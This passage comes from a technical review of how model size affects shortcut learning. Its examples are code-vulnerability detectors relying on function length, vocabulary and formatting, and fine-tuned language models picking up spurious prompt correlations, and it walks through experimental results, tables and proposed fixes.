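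Other shortcuts included synonyms of "honestly", a sentence naming a country instead of a city, formal instead of casual language, and text rewritten in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. The team added the same five shortcuts to Go Emotions, a set of short comments labelled by emotion. In beer reviews, where the task was to rate how the beer felt in the mouth, the shortcuts were whether the review also discussed aroma and whether it praised the aroma.

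This table gives the fall in macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, between the normal and reversed tests:

| Data | Shortcut | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | "Honestly" | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Yelp | Synonyms | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Yelp | Country or city | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Yelp | Formal or casual | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Yelp | Author's style | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
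| Go Emotions | "Honestly" | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Go Emotions | Synonyms | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Go Emotions | Country or city | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Go Emotions | Formal or casual | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Go Emotions | Author's style | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Beer | Aroma discussed | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Beer | Aroma praised | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The 7-billion-parameter model lost less than BERT in all twelve cases, often by a wide margin. This looks much like the contrast in the commit test. But the 13-billion-parameter model lost more than the 7-billion one in eight cases and less in only three. If size caused the improvement over BERT, nearly doubling it should not have undone part of that improvement so often. The improvement over BERT could instead come from the difference between encoders and decoders, or from the Llama models' much larger pretraining data, and neither explanation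 gives a reason to expect a further improvement from 7 to 13 billion parameters.

The most striking result in the table, the larger model's drop of 0.56 for "honestly", is also one of the least reliable. Zhou and colleagues don't mark it as statistically significant, although they do mark the 7-billion-parameter model's drop of 0.04, probably because the larger model's training runs gave very different results. The larger model also scored unusually well on the normal version of that test, 0.72 compared with 0.51 for the smaller one, which would be expected if it had learned to use the word.

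A third decoder, Llama 3 8B, is almost the same size as Llama 2 7B but had more and better pretraining data. On Yelp, it was more robust to synonyms and place names but less robust to author's style. When the praise for aroma became misleading, its score fell by 0.23, compared with 0.03 for Llama 2 7B. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better models may detect subtler features and so be more susceptible to subtle shortcuts. That would fit the idea that the large vulnerability detectors switched from using code size to using features outside the 23 metrics, although a comparison of two models can't establish it.

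### Sentence patterns that reveal the subject

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, avoided differences in architecture by fine-tuning three sizes of one model, OLMo-2, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They created a grammatical shortcut by taking facts from Wikipedia in domains such as countries, occupations and musical genres, and writing every fact within a domain with the same sequence of parts of speech. A country fact might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France."

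In all 21,606 training sentences, the sentence pattern revealed the domain. The team then tested the models on facts written in another domain's pattern. A model that had learned to answer with a country only when given the country pattern should fail on a country fact written in the genre pattern.

The table shows the share of correct answers, first with the domain's own pattern and then with another domain's:

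| Parameters | Wording from training | Words with opposite meaning | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.53 → 0.44 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 0.63 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 → 0.40 | 0.93 → 0.56 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

All three models lost between 0.4 and 0.55 when the training wording moved to another domain, and the loss did not steadily rise or fall with model size. Replacing words with their opposites while keeping the pattern hardly affected the answers within a domain. Larger models handled paraphrases much better within the domain, but the largest model lost the most when the paraphrase came from another domain.

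The extra capacity improved performance on paraphrases but did not help the models separate the fact from its sentence pattern. The training data gave them little reason to do so, because the team deliberately used neutral phrases such as "is associated with" that do not reveal what kind of fact a sentence expresses. In a real question about Paris, words such as "country" or "food" would identify the subject. Here the sentence pattern was the clearest clue available, so the experiment shows that size does not protect a model from a perfect correlation, but it is weaker evidence about shortcuts that compete with a clear core feature.

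### Exceptions that a model can only memorize

A model has more to gain from using other features when the shortcut has exceptions. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) controlled the share of exceptions in invented biographies and trained language models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on them from scratch. Each biography gave a person's date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city.

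The team assigned each surname a typical value for every attribute, such as birthplace. Each person received their surname's value with probability $\rho$ and a random value otherwise. If $\rho$ is 0.9, a model can usually guess a person's birthplace from the surname alone, but it must memorize the birthplaces of people whose birthplace doesn't match their surname.

During pretraining, the models saw descriptions of 10,000 people, each worded 50 ways. The team then trained the models to answer questions about half of these people and tested them on the other half. The team also trained them to reply "I don't know" to questions about unfamiliar people. As $\rho$ rose, the models recalled fewer facts about people they had seen and said "I don't know" less often about people they had not seen. Larger models showed the same decline.

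This is useful evidence because the pretraining data was identical and the researchers controlled the shortcut exactly. But a model can't discover a rule that determines a person's birthplace from their full name, so the alternative to using the surname is memorizing each person. A vulnerability detector could in principle learn what a buffer overflow looks like. The result therefore applies more to exceptions caused by missing information or wrong labels than to exceptions that better analysis could explain.

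### The same training data at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of sizes. It examines Tülu 3, a family of assistants that the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models. The versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters learned from the same fine-tuning examples and went through similar later training.

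The fine-tuning data combines many datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour, and features of their prompts can become shortcuts. For example, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, and 85% of these uses come from one programming dataset. A Tülu 3 model sometimes answered formally worded requests with unrequested code.

To measure such an effect, Murray and colleagues took ordinary prompts, inserted the suspected trigger and counted how much more often the behaviour appeared. They compared the three sizes on three correlations:

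| Feature of the prompt | Behaviour learned from the data |
|---|---|
| Written in Malay or Indonesian | Very short answer |
| Contains "Write a Python function" | Code without an introductory sentence |
| Gives a character's backstory in a maths problem | A particular format for the solution |

All three models learned all three correlations to a significant degree. The smallest followed them most consistently, but the team found no obvious pattern across sizes and concluded that scaling did not greatly change how well models learned them. If a fifty-fold increase in parameters could remove this kind of dependence on correlations, this experiment should have shown it.

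Murray and colleagues changed one feature and kept the task almost the same, so their method measures sensitivity to that feature, which the commit test did not determine. Translation changes more than one feature of a prompt, so the Malay test isolates the effect of a single feature less well than the other tests do, but it still preserves the question's meaning.

Unlike the link between code length and vulnerability, these correlations cause no errors on the examples a model learns them from. A model that leaves out the introduction whenever it sees "Write a Python function" gets all of those examples right. The data includes examples where a behaviour should occur but few where it should not. Predicting vulnerability from length is wrong for most long functions in PrimeVul, so a detector can reduce its training errors by learning a better feature.

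Some of the learned correlations did reduce accuracy. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of prompts contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other datasets. Most of the answers in that dataset used a Python tool that Tülu 3 could not run. Adding LaTeX to new problems without changing their meaning made the model try to use the tool 50% more often, and accuracy fell because the model made up the tool's output. On 1,500 logic questions, a superficial change of format made Tülu 3 write much shorter answers and lowered its accuracy by 14%.

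Changing the training data was far more effective than changing the model's size. About 250 examples had taught Tülu 3 to reject false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane, but it then also rejected the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained versions with fewer of these examples, or with added examples in which the claim was true, and both changes reduced the false denials. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that the balance of the data can determine whether a large model uses a shortcut.

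The team also searched for similar failures in commercial models from late 2025. Of the prompts that an automated search picked as most likely to cause an unjustified contradiction, 52% did so in Claude Haiku 4.5, 39% in Sonnet 4.5 and 9% in Opus 4.5. For unnecessary code, the figures were 28%, 15% and 32%. Anthropic has not published the models' sizes, and their training may differ, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of scale. They do show that a more capable model can be less prone to one such failure but not to another.

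### Superficial and structural shortcuts

The experiments so far measure how strongly a model relies on a shortcut, but a larger model could also replace a simple shortcut with a more complicated one. A shortcut can use superficial features, such as token counts, or structural features, which a model has to compute from how the parts of a problem fit together. Vompa and Tammet (2026) draw this distinction in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*.

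They used logic puzzles made of facts and rules, in which the model has to decide whether a particular statement is provable. For example, if A and B are facts and there is a rule that A and B imply C, then C is provable. In randomly generated puzzles, the answer had a correlation of 0.277 with the number of rules, 0.431 with the number of times the statement appeared, and 0.082 with the branching factor, a property of the network of rules.

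Vompa and Tammet weakened these shortcuts by making pairs of nearly identical puzzles with opposite answers, much like the fix pairs in PrimeVul. To make a puzzle unprovable, they removed facts or rules until the proof failed and added others to keep the counts similar. In the combined data, the three correlations fell to 0.019, 0.078 and −0.021.

Training 8-layer models on the pairs raised their accuracy on a different kind of puzzle by about 7 percentage points, but only when the models also learned to write out proof steps. Without the steps, the pairs had no clear effect on puzzles about as hard as the training puzzles. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that can reduce its errors only by using shortcuts has no other signal to learn from once the shortcuts are gone. A small vulnerability detector trained only on fix pairs could have the same problem.

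They then increased the depth from 8 to 128 layers with the improved training. For proof lengths within the training range, the models' immediate answers became about as accurate as answers reached step by step. A simple classifier could also recover more of the intermediate conclusions from the deeper models' internal vectors, which suggests that the extra layers carried out part of the proof. Adding capacity within each layer did not consistently help in the standard architecture.

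The experiment shows that a transformer can use additional layers for real analysis when the training encourages it. It does not measure how reliance on a shortcut changes with depth, because the main scaling results come from data where the shortcuts were already weak. PrimeVul contains some suitable pairs, but most of its functions are unpaired, and its labels do not include reasoning steps.

The distinction also helps with the commit test. Most of the 23 metrics are counts, and a deeper detector might respond less to these and more to features such as how a function's branches connect, which only a few of the metrics describe, and only roughly. That would be more sophisticated processing, but the feature could still be a shortcut.

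### Larger models in context

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tests models that process both images and text on UrbanCars, a set of pictures in which the background and a second object both correlate with the type of car. The rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both cues matched the car type, but only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. Larger models still tended to do slightly better when the cues conflicted, but most of the advantage of size appeared when the cues were helpful.

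*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examines 375 cases where the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and suggests that larger models may be more vulnerable to plausible wrong answers. When both models reasoned step by step, the larger model's typical disadvantage disappeared, although a clear one remained in about a quarter of the cases. Some of the improvement may be chance, because if researchers select comparisons where the larger model did badly, it will usually do better on a second test.

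Misleading examples in a prompt can produce a similar reversal without any fine-tuning. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a contest to find tasks on which larger language models did worse. In one winning task, the model had to judge from the probabilities whether a bet had been a good idea. The examples in the prompt described good bets that won and bad bets that lost, so the outcome was a perfect shortcut. The final question described a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won.

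Small models guessed at random. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy fell below chance once training reached about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. The larger models could find a pattern in the examples, but they used the wrong one. On several of the contest's tasks, accuracy recovered in still larger models, so McKenzie and colleagues warn that a trend may change direction as models grow. A comparison of code models at 125 million and 7 billion parameters could miss a rise and fall between those sizes, or a reversal above 7 billion.

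### When size helped, hurt or made no difference

The results depend mainly on whether the training data contains exceptions to the shortcut, and on whether extra capacity gives the model a better way to explain them:

| Effect of larger size | Conditions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | Larger pretrained models, ordinary training, some datasets | Pham and colleagues |
| Helped | Groups balanced by removing data | Sagawa and colleagues |
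| Helped | Core feature complicated but fully reliable | Sreekumar and Boddeti |
| Hurt | Reweighted data and a model that fits every example | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Hurt | Core feature unreliable and few exceptions | Sreekumar and Boddeti |
| No consistent effect | Training data with few or no exceptions | Shaib and colleagues, Murray and colleagues |
| No clear effect | Exceptions that a model can only memorize | Wang and colleagues |
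| No clear effect | Ordinary training from random weights | Pham and colleagues |

The detectors in Weissberg and colleagues' study were pretrained and then fine-tuned in the ordinary way, and PrimeVul contains many exceptions to the length shortcut. These conditions are closest to those in which Pham and colleagues found that size helped or did no harm. However, the improvement on Waterbirds was gradual, and language models from one family, trained on the same data, kept their shortcuts at every size. A fall in R² from 0.42 to nearly zero would be an unusually large effect for size alone, so differences in architecture, pretraining or measurement probably account for part of it.

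Shortcut use may depend more on whether the flaw is visible in the function than on the number of parameters. Researchers could test this by splitting vulnerable functions into those whose fix lies within the model's input and those whose fix lies outside it, then adding harmless code to both sets and measuring how much the output changes. If larger detectors use their capacity to recognise flaws, their output should change less than that of small detectors in the first set, but not necessarily in the second.

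## Simple features the 23 metrics miss, and code edits that test for them

Weissberg and colleagues compute all 23 metrics from a function's syntax tree, but a language model receives the full text. Suppose a programmer renames `copy_rows` to `png_read_rows`, indents it with tabs instead of spaces, and puts a fifty-word comment above the loop. The numbers of variables, loops, parameters and return statements stay the same, and the comment adds at most one node to the tree. But all three edits change the model's input, and the comment adds dozens of tokens. A detector that responded to any of these changes would be using a simple feature, and its response would appear as unexplained variance in the commit test.

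Researchers have measured how well these simple features predict vulnerability by training classifiers on them alone. They have also tested whether detectors rely on the features by editing code and observing the detectors' output.

### Classifiers that only count words

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, trained a classifier on how often each word appears in a function, with no information about the order of the words. It used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and the whole experiment took 30 minutes on a laptop. They compared its F1 with the best published results on three datasets:

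| Dataset | Share of functions labelled vulnerable | Word counts | Best published F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.11 | 0.48 |

The F1 on Devign overstates how well word counts work, because flagging every function would give an F1 of about 0.65. Accuracy is more informative. Word counts reached 63.2%, compared with 52.1% for calling every function safe and 67.6% for the best published detector. On BigVul, flagging every function would give an F1 of only about 0.09, so 0.86 is a very high score for a classifier that ignores word order. The low score on DiverseVul shows that word counts don't work well on every dataset.

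Chiu (2026), in *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features*, trained three logistic regressions on a random split of Devign. The first used five code metrics: lines of code, approximate cyclomatic complexity, number of tokens, deepest nesting of braces and number of parameters. The second used the frequencies of single tokens and neighbouring pairs, and the third used both sets of features. The areas under the precision-recall curve were 0.638, 0.638 and 0.642, respectively. Adding token frequencies to the metrics improved the result very little, so the two kinds of feature probably carry much the same information on this dataset.

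Neither kind did much better than random guessing on another project. When Chiu trained on functions from the video software FFmpeg and tested on the emulator QEMU, every version scored between 0.42 and 0.44. Random guessing would score about 0.43, the share of QEMU's functions that are vulnerable.

On PrimeVul, words contain information that length does not. Bian and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the frequencies of identifiers and symbols, giving less weight to those that appear in most functions. They compared it with ranking by length alone and with four fine-tuned models. They also calculated an AUROC using only vulnerable and safe functions whose lengths differ by no more than about 5%:

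| Ranking by | AUROC, all functions | AUROC, similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.813 | 0.502 |
| Word frequencies | 0.848 | 0.647 |
| CodeBERT | 0.836 | 0.670 |
| UniXcoder | 0.826 | 0.687 |
| CodeT5 | 0.837 | 0.683 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.834 | 0.710 |

CodeBERT, UniXcoder and GraphCodeBERT each have about 125 million parameters, and the part of CodeT5 that the team used is similar in size. When all functions were included, the word-frequency classifier ranked them better than any of these four pretrained models did and had a higher F1, about 0.27 compared with 0.22 to 0.23. Among functions of similar length, it scored 0.15 above chance, while the pretrained models scored 0.17 to 0.21 above chance. Vocabulary could therefore account for most of what the pretrained models achieve beyond length, although these scores don't prove that it does.

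Word frequencies alone give a higher F1 than either of the two 7-billion-parameter detectors reached, which makes it more plausible that those detectors use unmeasured simple features. However, the word-frequency classifier's output also rises with length (rank correlation 0.79 among safe functions), so a detector that used words in the same way would probably respond to code size in the commit test too. To get an R² near zero, the large detectors would have to use words that indicate something other than code size, such as the names of a particular project's functions.

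### Labels that one function cannot settle

Risse and colleagues also asked whether the task is possible. They drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of the three datasets, and two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reviewing them. The researchers judged 151 of the 300 to be real sources of vulnerabilities, but could not confirm any of these vulnerabilities from the function's code alone.

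Most of these cases depended on what another function does or on which arguments the function receives. `copy_rows` depends on its arguments, because the missing check never causes an overflow if every caller allocates a large enough buffer. The researchers then took 90 functions labelled safe and, for 82 of them, invented a context in which the function would be vulnerable.

Code can be evidence of a flaw without proving it. A function that copies strings without checking the buffer is more likely to be vulnerable than one that checks, even if some callers make sure the string fits. The team therefore goes too far in concluding that spurious correlations are the only plausible explanation for the high scores in this field. But the finding does imply a limit on what deeper analysis could achieve, so even a detector that analyzes the code well could improve its predictions by using length,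 vocabulary or the identity of the project.

Fix pairs, which match a vulnerable function with its repaired version, partly avoid the problem of uncertain labels. Programmers usually leave the code around a function much the same when they repair it, so a model should give the vulnerable version a higher output than the repaired one.

### Reformatting, renaming and other harmless edits

Researchers edited code to expose shortcuts well before the commit test. *Broken Promises* (Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) describes a function from the PHP language with a flaw in how it converts a value's type. LineVul flagged the function, but its attention weights were highest on a harmless line that declares a 3-by-3 matrix of `float` numbers. The tokens with the most weight, `float` and the double braces around the numbers, occurred together in 198 vulnerable and 67 safe training functions. When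 the team wrote the numbers in a more complicated way and slightly changed the layout, LineVul classified the function as safe, although the flaw was still there.

The team then ran BigVul's test functions through an automatic formatter, using the house styles of Chromium, Google, LLVM and Mozilla. Reformatting changes line breaks and spacing but not what the code does. The balanced accuracy of CodeT5+, a model with 223 million parameters, fell from 94.6% to about 59%. LineVul's fell from 93.1% to between 57.7% and 59.0%. (Imgrund and colleagues list LineVul at 249 million parameters, twice the usual count.)

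Trailing spaces in the dataset may explain much of this. Bian and colleagues found these invisible characters at the ends of lines in 59% of the BigVul functions that security fixes had changed, but in only 2.3% of the others. A rule that flagged every function with trailing spaces would therefore have a balanced accuracy of about 78%. The formatter removes these spaces. None of the 23 metrics could have captured this shortcut, because they are computed from syntax trees, which contain no whitespace.

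Three much smaller detectors in the same experiment, with 0.2 to 1.7 million parameters, scored 60% to 63% both before and after reformatting. Two of them take a graph of the program as input, and the graph doesn't include layout. In this experiment, the larger models depended far more on layout, a simple feature, than the smaller ones did, probably because only the larger models' input contained it.

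Removing comments and replacing variable names with random letters, on top of reformatting, lowered both CodeT5+ and LineVul to about 50%, the level of guessing. This drop is weaker evidence of a shortcut, since a name like `buffer_size` also helps a human reviewer understand the code.

A year later, LineVul looked much more stable. Ni, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection*, made four kinds of edit to the test functions of MegaVul, a larger dataset. They removed all comments, inserted irrelevant ones, inserted a line of code that does nothing, and renamed parameters and local variables. This table gives the F1 before the edits and the range across the four:

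| Detector | Parameters | Original F1 | F1 after edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | 125 million | 0.195 | 0.183–0.196 |
| SVulD | 126 million | 0.172 | 0.163–0.186 |
| ReVeal (graph-based) | 1.1 million | 0.125 | 0.093–0.099 |
| Devign (graph-based) | 1.0 million | 0.122 | 0.073–0.075 |
| IVDetect (graph-based) | 1.0 million | 0.141 | 0.025–0.055 |

None of these edits reformatted the code. The trailing-space clue is also much weaker in MegaVul, where Bian and colleagues found it in 8% to 9% of vulnerable or repaired functions and 2% of the rest. The findings that LineVul's performance collapsed on BigVul and stayed stable on MegaVul can therefore both be correct, because a detector can only learn shortcuts present in its training data.

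F1 is also an insensitive measure of how a model responds to an edit. Inserting comments into every function may raise most of the model's outputs, but F1 changes only when an output crosses the threshold, and new true positives can offset new false positives. Ni and colleagues would have learned more about length by lengthening only some of the functions.

Training on edited code does not reliably solve the problem. Risse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which detectors became robust to the edits used in training but not to others.

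### Edits that remove the vulnerability

A detector that ignored its input and always gave the same answer would pass every test with harmless edits. To catch this, the test also needs edits that should change the answer. In *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) built a framework with some edits that keep the feature that makes the code vulnerable and others that remove it. They applied it to five deep-learning detectors.

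When the vulnerability remained after an edit, the five detectors changed their prediction in only about 2% of cases, but when the edit removed the vulnerability, they still predicted "vulnerable" in about 84% of cases. These results are much closer to those of a detector that never changes its answer (0% and 100%) than to those of a perfect detector (0% on both measures). Edits involving spurious features lowered the recall of graph-based detectors by up to 29%.

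If the output of a large model such as StarCoder 2 barely changes when someone adds unused variables, the model may be analysing the code, or it may be responding to something that neither the variables nor a repair would change. A high output that falls after a repair but stays high after a harmless edit of the same size would be much better evidence of analysis. These published averages cover all five detectors, so they don't show whether model size made a difference.

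### Repairs that raise the output

The most detailed edit test comes from Bian and colleagues, who began with a function that reads ZIP files in the SerenityOS operating system. The function did not check the lengths of two fields, so it could read past the end of its input. The repair added the checks. Fine-tuned CodeBERT flagged the repaired version as vulnerable but not the original. The team then inserted comments into the original where the repair would have gone. The comments contained no words but had as many tokens as the repair, and CodeBERT flagged this version too.

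The team calls this fix reversal. PairRank is their name for the percentage of fix pairs that a detector puts in the right order, and guessing gives 50%. Most repairs lengthen the function, so ranking by length alone gave only 13.6% on the 564 test pairs. Word frequencies gave 36.3%. The four fine-tuned models scored between 41.9% and 45.6%, with large differences according to how much the repair lengthened the function:

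| Change in length | Pairs | CodeBERT | UniXcoder | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 64 | 50.8% | 44.5% | 47.7% | 60.2% |
| Up to 2% longer | 176 | 48.9% | 53.7% | 56.0% | 51.4% |
| 2–5% longer | 89 | 43.8% | 39.3% | 49.4% | 41.0% |
| 5–15% longer | 119 | 34.9% | 34.5% | 38.2% | 36.6% |
| Over 15% longer | 91 | 25.8% | 28.0% | 31.9% | 19.2% |

When the repair hardly changed the length, the detectors performed close to chance. A detector that recognised the flaw but also responded to length should do well on these pairs, because length has little influence there. But the smallest repairs are also the hardest to detect, so the first two rows don't prove that the models don't use content.

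### Splitting a change into content and length

A long repair changes both what the code does and how much of it there is. To separate the two, Bian and colleagues write the detector's output as $s(c, L)$, where $c$ is the content and $L$ the logarithm of the length. With $v$ for the vulnerable version and $r$ for the repaired one, the difference between the outputs is

$$s(c_v, L_v) - s(c_r, L_r) = \underbrace{s(c_v, L_r) - s(c_r, L_r)}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{s(c_v, L_v) - s(c_v, L_r)}_{\text{length}}.$$

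The new quantity, $s(c_v, L_r)$, is the output for the vulnerable code at the length of the repaired code. Suppose a detector scores the vulnerable version 0.30 at its own length and 0.45 at the length of the repaired version, which scores 0.40. The content term is then 0.45 − 0.40 = +0.05, which favours the right order, and the length term is 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15. The total is −0.10, so the detector ranks the pair in the wrong order even though it responds somewhat to the flaw.

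These detectors have no separate input for length, so the team approximated $s(c_v, L_r)$ by padding the vulnerable version where the repair would go. They selected 133 pairs in which the repair made the function longer, all changes lay within the first 500 tokens, and padding could make the two lengths exactly equal for every model. The main padding was real comments from unrelated safe functions, excluding any that mentioned checks, errors, bounds or security. They also tried comments written by a language model, declarations of unused variables, and comments made only of hyphens.

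This table gives PairRank when the padded vulnerable version is exactly as long as the repaired one:

| Padding | CodeBERT | UniXcoder | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 28% | 22% | 19% |
| Real comments | 83% | 49% | 56% | 77% |
| Model-written comments | 51% | 33% | 41% | 81% |
| Unused variables | 71% | 60% | 48% | 39% |
| Hyphens only | 28% | 36% | 24% | 84% |

Adding twice as many tokens of real comments made the vulnerable version the longer one and raised PairRank further, to between 59% and 91%. With only a few lines of irrelevant comments added, detectors went from ranking most of these pairs wrongly to ranking most of them correctly.

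When the team added the same real comments to both versions, PairRank stayed between 20% and 33%. They conclude that the difference in length caused the change. But any effect of the comments' words would also cancel out when both versions contain them, so this control doesn't rule out the words as a cause. The other kinds of padding are better evidence. If only the number of tokens mattered, they would all have had the same effect, but for CodeBERT the results range from 28% to 83%.

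Length still affects CodeBERT's output. Hyphens raised it in 85% of the pairs and real comments in 98%, though the rise from hyphens rarely lifted it above the output for the repaired version. CodeBERT seems to respond to both length and ordinary text. Hyphens made almost no difference to GraphCodeBERT's output, so "length shortcut" describes its behaviour less well.

CodeBERT's high values in the table are therefore poor evidence that it recognises flaws when the lengths are equal. Part of the 83% may be due to the comments themselves, and CodeBERT scored only about 49% on real pairs with almost equal lengths.

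### Comments and the commit test

When code is padded with comments, a detector can use a simple feature that the 23 metrics almost completely miss. The number of nodes in the syntax tree normally rises with length in tokens, but not when the added tokens are comments. If a commit adds only a comment and a detector's output rises, R² falls even though the detector has responded only to extra text.

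Unlike comments, declarations of unused variables raise the count of local variables and the size of the tree. UniXcoder, which had the highest R² in the commit test, responded more to these declarations than to any comments of the same length. CodeBERT, on which LineVul is based, responded most to real comments, and LineVul had the lowest R² of the three small detectors. This pattern is consistent with part of LineVul's response to length coming from text that the metrics ignore. But two models and 133 pairs are limited evidence, and UniXcoder's stronger response to declarations disappeared when the padding was twice as long.

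The metrics leave out comments, but this can explain the large detectors' near-zero R² only if their predictions depend much more on comments, names or layout than on the amount of code. All five detectors received the same kinds of commit, so the omission lowers R² for the small models too. No study in this literature has tested CodeGen 2.5 or StarCoder 2 on functions padded with comments.

### Removing the length shortcut

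Training data strongly affects the length shortcut, even when the model stays the same. Bian and colleagues found that CodeBERT's PairRank was 60.2% when they trained and tested it on BigVul, compared with 41.9% on PrimeVul. BigVul's vulnerability rate rises less steeply with length, and the team had added the repaired versions of 98% of the vulnerable training functions as safe examples. On this data, CodeBERT had learned the opposite tendency, to rate longer functions as safer, and it ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the repair lengthened the function by more than 15%.

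The team then changed the training set in two ways and trained CodeBERT again each time:

| BigVul training set | PairRank | PairRank, repair adds over 15% | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.2% | 82% | 0.572 |
| Steeper link between length and vulnerability | 52.7% | 61% | 0.559 |
| No repaired versions | 47.8% | 51% | 0.572 |
| Both changes | 45.3% | 44% | 0.571 |

F1 barely changed, but the detector went from classifying most repairs correctly to misclassifying most of them. Two detectors with the same F1 can therefore differ greatly in how much they rely on length, and capacity does not explain the difference here. A comparison of small and large models has to use the same training data for both, which Weissberg and colleagues did for fine-tuning but could not do for pretraining.

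Bian and colleagues also developed a training method, CFVul, to make the detector rely less on function length. The detector reads the whole function in overlapping windows of up to 128 tokens, and its classification head receives the length as a separate input. During training, an extra loss compares the vulnerable and repaired versions of each function at the same length value and penalizes the detector if the repaired version ranks higher. When the detector is in use, CFVul replaces the real length with each of 32 typical lengths and averages the outputs.

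CFVul raised CodeBERT's PairRank on PrimeVul from 41.9% to 59.4%. For repairs that lengthen the function by more than 15%, PairRank rose from 25.8% to 48.4%, which is still no better than guessing. But AUROC among functions of similar length barely changed, from 0.670 to 0.675. Most of the gain came from a weaker response to length, and the detector did not become noticeably better at recognising vulnerable code. These results come from a single training run.

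F1 fell from 0.225 to 0.193 because length helps predict the labels in PrimeVul's test set. When the team gave the same trained model the functions' true lengths, F1 rose to 0.229 and PrimeVul's PairRank dropped to 39.4%. Detectors selected for F1 will tend to keep the shortcut, as Bombari and Mondelli's theory would predict.

The detector still responded to padding even with its separate length input controlled. Adding real comments raised its output in 74% of the 133 pairs, compared with 98% for ordinary CodeBERT. The network can still estimate a function's length from the text, so controlling the separate input doesn't remove that information.

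### Models with 7 billion parameters or more

The largest model tested with harmless edits in these studies is ChatGPT, which Ni and colleagues list at 175 billion parameters. They prompted it with a few examples instead of fine-tuning it. Its F1 was 0.078 on a sample of functions, and no edit changed it by more than 0.012, which is less than the sampling error of 0.016. The detector was also already so close to useless that edits could hardly make it worse, so the result is almost no evidence about its use of simple features.

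*How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two models of a more relevant size, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B, on artificial C and C++ examples and tested them on Java. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B flagged 76.3% of the safe Java samples as vulnerable. That rose to 86.6% after training on about 3,100 examples, and to 100% after two passes through about 70,700. F1 stayed between 0.65 and 0.69 throughout, because about half of the samples are vulnerable, so flagging everything gives 0.68.

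To find out what Qwen3-8B relied on, the team tested the version trained on 3,100 examples by giving it each Java sample's syntax tree as text instead of the source code. The share of safe samples that it flagged fell from 86.6% to 58.3%. They take this as evidence that the model had memorized surface cues from C and C++, such as library function names, which the tree format disrupts. The drop was largest for weak random number generators, where class names like `Random` and `SecureRandom` are strong clues.

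But the model also caught fewer vulnerabilities in this format, 72.3% instead of 94.8%. Its balanced accuracy rose only from about 54% to 57%, so the main effect was that it flagged less code, whether vulnerable or safe. The tree text is also about four times as long as the source and unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, so this edit is much less precise than adding a comment or renaming a variable. The share of safe samples that Llama 3.1-8B flagged fell less, from 98.3% to 90.5%. The study does show that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model can make it flag nearly any code in a new language, and that F1 can hide this.

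Cichoń and Dmitruk tested far more models, 68 in total, by prompting them without fine-tuning. Of these, 61 were open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters. Sixty-four of the 68 gave both versions of a fix pair the same answer more often than chance would produce. Their answers depended mostly on the text that both versions share, and for most of these models, the repair did not reliably change the answer.

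The models' internal vectors contained more information than their answers. For 67 models, the team trained a linear probe to rank the two versions in a fix pair and tested it on unseen projects. A repair usually adds code, so the probe could have succeeded by estimating length. To check this, the team looked separately at 564 pairs whose lengths differed by less than 5%. The probe ranked a median of 78% of these correctly, compared with 64% for word frequencies. The vectors therefore contain information about repairs that neither length nor vocabulary explains.

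The probe may still rely on a simple feature that the 23 metrics miss. On 125 pairs where the repair removed code, the median score fell to 55%, close to guessing. The probe had apparently learned to recognise the kind of code that repairs add, such as an extra check, rather than flaws in general. The experiment also does not show that the models use this information when they answer.

The length-matched results combine all 67 models, so they can't show whether there is a trend with model size. Within the Qwen3 family, the probe's accuracy on all pairs was 80.5% at 1.7 billion parameters and 81.6% at 4, 8 and 14 billion. But the probe's accuracy measures what the vectors contain, and the models' response to padding could change with size even if that accuracy doesn't.

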